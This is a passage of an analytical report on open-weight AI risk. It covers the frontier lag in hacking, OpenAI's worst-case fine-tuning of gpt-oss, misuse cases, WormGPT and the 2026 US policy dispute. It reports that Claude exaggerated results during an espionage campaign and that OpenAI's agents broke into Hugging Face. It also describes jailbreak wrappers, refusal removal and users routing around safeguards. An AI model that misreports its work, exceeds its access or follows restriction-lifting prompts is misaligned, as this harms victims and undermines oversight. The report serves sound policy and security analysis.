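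Other testers chose different models for comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a different lag for short tasks than for simulated networks. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks the lag using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several general benchmarks.

| Source | Ability tested | Matching closed model | GLM-5.2's lag |
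|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |

The same model was therefore three to seven months behind. AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long task.

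More recent estimates differ in the same way. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber ability. In December the engineer Sebastian Raschka found a much shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the time. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the model's score on a general index matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 Raschka's figure had risen to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without an open model beating Kimi K3.1 Pro.

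Raschka's figures cover general ability and Epoch AI's cover hacking, so they do not contradict each other. Open models may well be further behind in hacking than in general ability, since AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, which is closer to Raschka's result. The lag also varies by developer. Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out.

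AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from early and mid-2025, and 4 to 7 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. It warned that these figures were not a forecast of how soon open models would match April's jumps.

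The longer cyber estimates are more relevant than the general ones to someone planning a hospital's defences, but planning for the shortest estimate would be safer. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

A developer can run its own tests to find the limit before it publishes anything. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify gpt-oss but not train such a model from scratch.

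They first removed its refusals with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still did well on ordinary benchmarks.

Then they tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges, with a terminal and a browser. They compared the results with three open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger protection.

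In biology the training helped a lot, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The modified gpt-oss scored higher than the other open models on most tests, usually by a little, but lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. The training made hardly any difference in hacking, where the original model had never refused the tests. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

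This method addresses the real question much better than counting refusals. It has weaknesses, several of which Wallace and colleagues list. Their training data was limited and their harness was simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. They also did not fine-tune the other open models. Doing so would probably have raised those models' scores and made gpt-oss look less exceptional. And o3 was no longer the most worrying closed model in biology, because OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as "High".

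The hacking result is also out of date. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, which had little to do with security. Developers have since worked hard to fix those faults, because they also make agents bad at ordinary office work. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack without anyone fine-tuning it for crime. AISI and CAISI have published no worst-case version of their tests on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so their results show roughly what a user gets when first downloading the models.

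Tse and colleagues now call such worst-case tests a necessary step before publishing weights. That is a notable commitment from Z.ai, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

### When small increases add up

Comparing each release with the last one can hide a growing total risk, as Wallace and colleagues themselves pointed out. In the invented example, suppose ten developers in turn publish models that each add 0.3 percentage points to the risk for the city's water. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but the risk has gone from 2% to 5%. The 2026 releases show a similar pattern in ability. GLM-5.2 was a modest improvement on DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Kimi K3 was a modest improvement on GLM-5.2. By the end of July, people could download a model that sometimes completes an attack no model had completed before April.

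Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to look at the absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues do this with fixed "red lines", levels of danger at which a developer should suspend the release. Their red lines are lower for open models than for closed ones, because an attacker can get more out of the weights than the developer intended. They also want developers to review periodically whether a series of individually acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable risk.

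Another part of their framework reintroduces the problem by recommending only light checks for models well below the closed frontier. The frontier moves, so by December 2026 a model with the hacking skills that Mythos Preview had in April would count as well below it. A developer who relied on that rule alone would give the same dangerous ability less scrutiny every month.

There is a reasonable case for letting the limits rise over time. Software makers repair flaws and defenders get better tools, so an ability that was dangerous in April may be less dangerous a year later. Tse and colleagues include this in their calculation as "societal resilience". But a limit should rise only if defences have improved, and the release of a stronger closed model is not evidence that they have.

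### Filtering the training data, and releasing in stages

Tse and colleagues cite recent studies that filtered dangerous material out of the training data. Models trained on the filtered data resisted later harmful fine-tuning much better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

OpenAI had less encouraging results after filtering hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cutting several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected this to lower the model's biology scores, but once they had removed its refusals, the model did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model without the same cuts. This was a weak test of filtering because about half the data in the reduced datasets remained, but it suggests that a developer has to remove a great deal of data to make a difference.

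Filtering also cannot stop someone from supplying the missing information later, for example by giving the model a web browser to look it up. Filtering is probably better suited to biology than to hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but cannot so easily separate material on hacking from material on coding.

Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on August 14 the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding them. Z.ai first gave selected security firms access in controlled conditions, then gave other customers access, and then released the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) had proposed a similar approach in February, with developers opening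 a model in steps as they demonstrate its safety.

A staged release gives testers time to find a reason not to publish and gives defenders a head start. Two weeks is not long for either purpose. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had made public but not yet sent to users. Z.ai could not respond with a new filter, as the provider of a closed model could have. That left the most useful remedy to Mozilla, which can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

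## People who intend harm and the models they use

The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measured what an attacker could do with open-weight models. In most documented cases, though, the attackers used closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Closed models account for most documented cases partly because their providers can monitor customers, while a criminal who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with any provider.

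### Espionage through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group wanted intelligence from about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

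The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, inside a larger system that gave tasks to many copies of Claude and tracked their progress. The group misled Claude about the purpose of the work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a network, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

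AI contributed labour and speed more than new methods. Most of the tools were standard security programs that anyone can download. Claude also exaggerated its results, reporting stolen passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. A well-funded state group might have got into the same few organisations without AI by using more staff or taking more time.

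The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and the authorities. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so it could not tell whether the group was also using other models or switched to another afterwards.

### A zero-day from an unidentified model

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker does. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google's investigators believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password get past the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Several criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw,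 and that warning may have stopped the attack before it began.

Nobody had the attackers' conversations with a model, so Google inferred the use of AI from the attack program, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw. This is good evidence that a model helped write the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked for help with the code. Google had high confidence that AI helped with both, partly because the flaw came from a developer's mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of mistake that language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss.

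Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, and did not name another. The case is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that criminals prefer open-weight models.

### The scam network in Poipet

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers to take people's money. They used ChatGPT to invent these characters, write and translate messages, and make images of forged documents such as passports.

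ChatGPT probably helped most with language, a task that does not need a frontier model. An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), noted that AI might make scammers' messages more engaging and less obviously the work of non-native speakers.

OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, where the scam network contacted some of its targets. The scammers' own messages suggest that they approached hundreds of people and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

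Some of the scammers may have been victims themselves. The network used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the network also made fake job advertisements aimed at people in India. The person typing into ChatGPT may therefore have been working under threat for someone else who intended the fraud.

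### Biology research with unclear intent

Intent is even harder to establish in the five biology cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company said people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It described the users as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The published evidence shows a risk of malicious use but does not establish that any took place.

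The first investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more harmful, and a military institute was going to carry it out. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that resold Claude access to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer it.

The amount of help Claude gave varied. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with it, but classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the weakest models. Anthropic judged that these gave limited help, mostly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

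Two other researchers worked on toxins, largely without interference. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, but these projects involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The company said it banned the accounts because the users were in unsupported countries.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably detect intent in such technical work, and that it should offer its most advanced biology abilities only to vetted users. Vetting would help, but it has limits. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could answer questions about their intentions honestly and still pass. Judging people by their institution would also flag many harmless projects. When Anthropic examined 30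 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Why documented cases may overstate the role of closed models

Three of these four examples involved closed models, and in all three the model's provider published the findings. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says Anthropic could uncover the biology cases partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

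An example with invented numbers shows how strong this detection bias could be. Suppose criminals misuse closed models 400 times in a year and downloaded models 600 times. Providers notice and publish 20% of the closed-model cases. Investigators learn about 1% of the downloaded-model cases, perhaps by seizing a computer. The public hears of 80 cases with closed models and 6 with downloaded ones. Closed models would account for 93% of documented cases but 40% of all cases.

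Nobody knows what share of malicious use involves each kind of model. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how often criminals use AI-generated content, and how much harm it does, remain limited for models of every kind. Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic described its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found, rather than as typical misuse.

Providers occasionally learn about activity on other models that they would normally miss. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build targeting software was also running a model on an internal network. The platform in the first biology case used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic discovered both arrangements because the people involved were also using Claude.

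There is also evidence that many attackers prefer closed models. Google found state-backed and criminal groups using automated sign-ups and shared pools of accounts to get access to commercial models. They would have less reason to go to this trouble if a downloaded model worked as well for them.

Cost is one likely reason. RUSI estimates that the hardware for Kimi K3 would cost £220,000–260,000 to buy, or £31,000–34,000 a month to rent. This estimate assumes eight top-end chips, far fewer than Mozilla lists, so the real cost may be higher. Smaller models are much cheaper to run, but also less capable.

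Paying a host to run a model avoids the cost of hardware, and the host may not be looking for misuse. RUSI reviewed the public documentation of five prominent hosts and found none that described a mandatory safety classifier covering every request and answer. Customers could often add one, but a criminal would have no reason to. Some hosts may monitor more than they publish, so the review shows a gap in their stated protections but does not measure the rate of abuse.

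The balance could shift as open models improve. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 only vague instructions and let them work out the details. It argues that the hacker could now automate as much with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on the user's own hardware. This is an informed opinion rather than a test result, but it is consistent with AISI's measurements of the best open models on short hacking tasks.

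Little direct evidence supports the belief that malicious use is mainly an open-weight problem, though the published cases cannot disprove it. Limits on publishing weights would not have stopped the espionage group from using Claude or the Poipet network from using ChatGPT.

The cases also provide little evidence that attackers need the best model. Anthropic reported no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of distillation, despite the jailbreak of Fable 5 that alarmed US officials in June. It partly credits the models' safeguards. But Fable 5 went on sale only in June and was then unavailable for almost three weeks, so criminals had little time to try it.

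### What is inside WormGPT

Some criminals buy AI tools that sellers advertise as free of restrictions. The best-known name is WormGPT. The original, from 2023, used GPT-J, an existing open-source model, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*. After it shut down, other sellers took over the name.

The security firm Cato Networks (2025) investigated a later version of WormGPT that a seller offered through a Telegram chatbot. The researchers got the chatbot to reply that it ran on Grok, xAI's model. Such replies can be wrong, but the researchers also obtained the system prompt, the standing instructions that a seller adds to every conversation. It instructed Grok to ignore its restrictions. Cato concluded that the product appeared to be a wrapper, meaning a layer of instructions and software around someone else's model.

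The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that a second product under the same name used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. All three tools therefore relied on a model that a legitimate developer had trained. Three products are too few to represent the whole market. A criminal group could also train its own model, but few sellers would have a reason to pay for that.

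The underlying model affects whether its developer can shut the product down. If the Telegram bot sent its requests to xAI's service, xAI could cut off every customer at once by closing the seller's account. The seller of the Mixtral version can run a private copy, which Mistral cannot shut down. Press reports that call both products "malicious AI" hide this difference, and the buyers may not know about it either.

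A criminal who can run a model with its refusals removed has little need to pay for WormGPT, because such models are available for free. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which refers to this removal. Many of these are probably variants of the same few models, and people also download them for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction.

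### What the attacker already has

How much a model helps someone cause harm depends on the skills they already have. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware. The model supplied the central skill this person lacked. An experienced programmer could have written the ransomware without a model and would mainly have saved time by using one.

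Developers often test models for dangerous abilities without specifying what kind of attacker they have in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (June 2026), Zhang proposes that they describe the attacker before testing begins, as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise one developer may test how much a model helps a novice and another how much it helps an expert, and readers will compare the results as if they measured the same thing. Zhang considers this especially urgent for open-weight models because their release is irreversible.

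The taxonomy has six attributes. Here is how they might apply to two of the cases:

| Attribute | Espionage group | Poipet scam network |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | High: it built its own system around Claude Code | Low: ordinary use of a chatbot |
| Prior domain knowledge | Professional hacking | Fraud and emotional manipulation |
| Organisational capacity | Operators who could hand access to other teams | Recruiters, managers and a large staff |
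| Operational infrastructure | Servers and standard hacking tools | Fake profiles and messaging accounts |
| Financial capacity | State funding | Unknown, but enough to house and feed workers |
| Time horizon | Long: it kept access for later use | Days to months, depending on the scam |

The scammers already had people and experience, but needed fluent messages in their victims' languages. A mediocre model can write those, so taking away the best models would barely affect the scammers. The espionage group had skilled hackers but needed more working hours, which required a model that could act for hours with little help. A much weaker model would have been far less useful.

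Whether someone can do harm with a model's help can also depend on their resources. The September 2026 report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided weapons. The group already had engineering knowledge and, unlike a teenager with the same software, hardware to install it in. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

Anthropic's biology classifiers show what can go wrong when a safeguard is designed for one kind of attacker. They were meant to stop a novice trying to make a known weapon, but the people in the five cases were trained scientists, some with access to laboratories. A written profile of the expected attacker would have made clear whom the classifiers were not designed to stop, even though it would not have predicted who would appear.

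None of the six attributes covers motive, so a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may have very similar profiles. A profile can indicate what someone could do with a model, which helps in planning tests, but it is less useful for identifying an attacker afterwards. Anthropic found lone criminals running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier, and warned investigators that sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is responsible.

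### Bans, policing, warrants and repairs

Banning an account is the fastest response to misuse of a closed model, and it does not require identifying the user. But it often stops the user only briefly. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the first biology platform, the operator returned within days. Other attackers used accounts that did not belong to them. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

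Bans work better when companies share information, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI, because one provider may see only part of an operation. Anthropic found a Chinese company running more than 20 dating apps on which some 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude wrote the characters' messages, and models from other developers suggested replies for paid human workers and edited the pictures. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so only someone who could see the whole business could detect the fraud. Bans don't work against criminals who run a model on their own computers, because they have no account to close.

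Police can arrest a fraudster whichever model the fraudster used, but they have far more cases than they can handle. RUSI's *Police Reform at a Glance* puts fraud in the UK at about 4.1 million incidents a year, an estimated 41% of all crimes against individuals. In 2023, charges equalled about 7% of recorded crimes of all types, down from 15% ten years earlier. British police can also do little about a scam compound in Cambodia without help from the Cambodian authorities, or about hackers working for a foreign government.

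International operations can still damage cybercriminal businesses. In *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot*, Wilson and Uren call Operation Endgame, a campaign by several countries against cybercriminals, a great success. But they warn that criminal businesses recover unless the pressure continues. RUSI's *Deputising UK Counter-Cybercrime Operations* considers letting private companies carry out narrowly defined operations for the state. This would add capacity, but a company might disrupt the wrong person's computers.

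Police need evidence to catch someone who uses an open-weight model to commit crimes. RUSI argues that UK ministers should clarify how investigatory powers apply to these models before criminals use them routinely. The main law on these powers is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs how the authorities intercept messages, obtain communications records and hack into devices. RUSI also argues that police, policymakers and researchers should build the necessary contacts, guidance and skills now.

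The evidence investigators could obtain depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts an open-weight model may have records of a suspect's requests, if it keeps any. If the suspect rents chips and installs the model on them, the rental company may know who paid but not what the model wrote. If the suspect owns the hardware, officers have to find it. It is unclear whether a company hosting another developer's model has the same duties under the Act as a phone or messaging company. Settling that in advance would save time in an urgent case.

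The Act already needs attention for other reasons. In Anderson's *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023), conducted for the government, the most substantial proposal concerned data that the intelligence agencies keep and examine. Privacy International's *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, from November 2026, argues that the Act leaves serious gaps around those agencies' own use of AI, and that these gaps can undermine people's rights. A clarification that only widened the state's access would make that problem worse. RUSI's case is stronger for powers aimed at a named suspect than for general monitoring of what people ask their models, most of which has nothing to do with crime.

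Hardening targets means making them harder to attack by repairing flaws, limiting what each account can reach and watching for intruders. It works even when defenders don't know the attacker's identity, model or motive. Google did not need to know which AI had contributed to the zero-day attack to help disrupt it, and the same repair would have stopped an experimental agent that found the flaw by accident. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions.

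Some defences are becoming less effective, however. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group using AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products started detecting it, so products that look for known malware will catch less. Limiting what an intruder can reach should remain more effective, because it does not depend on recognising the intruder's tools.

Repairing software also doesn't protect someone who has spent two months talking to a romance scammer in Poipet. The equivalent of hardening in this case is a messaging service that detects the scammer early, or a bank that holds a large first payment to a stranger long enough to ask the customer about it.

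## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Most documented misuse has involved closed models, but in July 2026 the argument in Washington was about open ones. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available to customers on July 16, the same day Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had broken into its systems. Over the next eleven days, US officials accused Moonshot of copying an American model and threatened sanctions, OpenAI admitted that its own agents were behind the break-in, dozens of companies signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive replied to the letter. Many of the people involved treated Kimi K3's abilities, training, country of origin and release as a single issue.

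### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 20 Axios reported that the Trump administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The options included procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

Later that week Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and had used others in Thailand, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. On July 23 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with financial sanctions or a place on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.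 China's commerce ministry responded by threatening countermeasures.

Kratsios made these accusations before anyone outside Moonshot could download Kimi K3. Both were about how the company had trained the model, and they would have been just as serious if Moonshot had planned to keep the weights private.

### The letter of July 24

The next day, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and 19 other companies and groups published their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). It argues that open weights increase competition, free customers from depending on one provider, and let businesses and universities use advanced models without training their own.

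The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control weights after publishing them, and modified versions are hard to trace, but they opposed a ban. They argued that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and repair flaws in a model that anyone may examine. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying.

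*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) does not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune, so the letter could be read as a defence of Chinese models, American models, or both. TechRadar also found it vague, which probably made it easier to sign. The letter had 77 signatories by July 27, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by August 3, according to Microsoft's copy.

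The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the biggest absentees and the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX had signed by August 3, but Anthropic had not.

OpenAI's signature was a little surprising. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had just called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. But OpenAI had published an open-weight model in 2025, and the letter did not commit it to publishing another.

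### Amodei's reply

Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a July 27 post on the company's website that it had never advocated one, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He thought it did not matter whether such a government published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, meaning that they do not reliably do what their developers intend. He thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones in these cases. But he argued that stopping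 American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

He supported three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

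Amodei acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to them. He thought limited cooperation might be possible on biological weapons, which threaten China too.

### What each side had to gain

Each side favoured policies that would help its own business. Nvidia sells chips, and the spread of free models gives more people a reason to buy computing power. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls this strategy "commoditizing a complement", meaning that a company gains when something its customers need alongside its product becomes cheaper. Nvidia would also lose sales under the chip controls that Amodei wants. Some later signatories use Chinese models themselves. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, sends some internal work to Kimi, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese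 AI use*.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a business that can run Kimi K3 for less has a reason to stop paying for Claude. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His own proposals would also help Anthropic. Two would slow its Chinese rivals, and the third would make open-weight developers pay for the kind of testing that Anthropic already does.

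### Is Kimi K3 dangerous?

The best public evidence in July came from British and American government testers. They published their results the day before the letter and found Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models at hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling access to those models, though with safeguards.

The results had little influence on the argument. Kratsios objected to how Moonshot had built Kimi K3, and Bessent threatened sanctions for theft. The signatories wrote about open models in general. Amodei wanted to use testing to determine how dangerous open models are, but he did not discuss the tests the two governments had just published.

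### Did Moonshot copy it unlawfully?

There is fairly good evidence that Moonshot used Claude's answers at some stage. In February 2026 Anthropic linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude aimed at skills such as coding and tool use. Anthropic is an interested party, but the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Moonshot and five other developers, including Z.ai.

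The February figure cannot be evidence that Moonshot copied Fable 5, which Anthropic did not launch until June. Moonshot also had little time to copy it, because customers could use Fable 5 for only three days before the export order and about two weeks between its return on July 1 and the launch of Kimi K3. Moonshot had probably finished most of the pre-training by then. Fable 5's answers would have been more useful for the fine-tuning that follows, and Moonshot could have done some of that in the time available.

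Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Distillation may also have contributed. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, told DW that the model's success was largely due to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

It is less clear whether any of this broke the law. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. The three agencies also call it a legitimate technique, but say the Chinese companies broke American providers' terms of use. Bessent threatened sanctions for covert, large-scale distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation does not cross it. When US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July, they warned only that some of the activity could amount to theft.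 The Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Proof of theft would be a reason to punish Moonshot, but it would not change how well Kimi K3 can break into a network or whether publishing its weights was dangerous. Distillation and open release are separate issues, because a company can distil a rival's model and keep the result private. Bessent combined them when he wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP", and the signatories similarly defended distillation in a letter about open weights.

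### Does it matter that Moonshot is Chinese?

Amodei worries mainly about which government will have the most powerful AI, so the nationality of a model's developer matters a great deal for that concern. It matters less for crime, because a ransomware gang could do the same damage with Kimi K3 if a French company had published it, though the United States would find it easier to agree on safety tests with France than with China.

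Some US officials and politicians fear instead that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on Chinese technology. NDTV reported that the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese in October. Open weights reduce this dependence because nobody can withdraw a company's own copy of Kimi K3, but the company would still need Moonshot for the next version.

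Amodei also argued that distillation matters because an authoritarian state trying to overtake the United States backs the companies doing it. The agencies made a weaker claim in September, saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that being aware of a campaign is different from directing it.

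The signatories, by contrast, appealed to nationality to oppose restrictions, arguing that the United States needs a strong open ecosystem to lead in AI. Just Security similarly argues that if the United States shut down open-weight development, governments and universities elsewhere would build on Chinese models instead. This is a good argument against restricting American open models, but it does not show that Chinese ones are safe.

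### Does publishing the weights add risk?

The two sides agreed on more than their public dispute suggested. Both accepted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but they disagreed about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

The signatories were thinking mainly of software, where a company can repair a flaw and send the fix to its users within days. Amodei, whose example was biology, feared that capable models could help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Both sides could be right about their own examples, in which case the answer depends on what a particular model is good at, and the government test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

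Amodei wanted pre-release testing to settle this disagreement. Tests could settle only part of it, because they measure what a model can do, not how many attackers will use it or how quickly hospitals will install patches.

The signatories also argued that closed models are no safer by default, because they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Three days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, one of the original 25 signatories. Few readers would have missed the connection, although the signatories did not name the incident.

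The breach is strong evidence against the idea that a model is safe as long as its developer keeps the weights. It also supports the complaint about secrecy, since OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks that outsiders didn't know about. But publishing the weights would not have prevented the attack, which came from the way OpenAI trained and tested the model. Other people could have downloaded the model and run it just as carelessly. Independent researchers might have spotted the behaviour earlier if they had been able to study the model, but a developer can give them access without releasing the weights to everyone.

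Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack is better evidence for the signatories' position, although one case cannot show whether defenders benefit more than attackers.

### What export controls can reach

Kimi K3's weights came from China, so US export controls had no American exporter to stop. The controls would also do little to contain a published American model, because people abroad could already have copies. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights.

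Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if officials apply them at the right points. One such point is the supply of technology to a developer, which is mainly what the Entity List restricts. AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* explains that American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to a listed company, and are likely to be refused. A listing could therefore make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model, but it would not remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. Banning American companies from using the model would need a different legal power, although ChinaTechNews.com reported that putting Chinese laboratories on the list would effectively block Americans' access to their models.

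Export law is also poorly suited to stopping distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Fortune (2026) that sending questions to a model over the internet "is not exporting the model". Other specialists had raised much the same objection to the June order on Fable 5.

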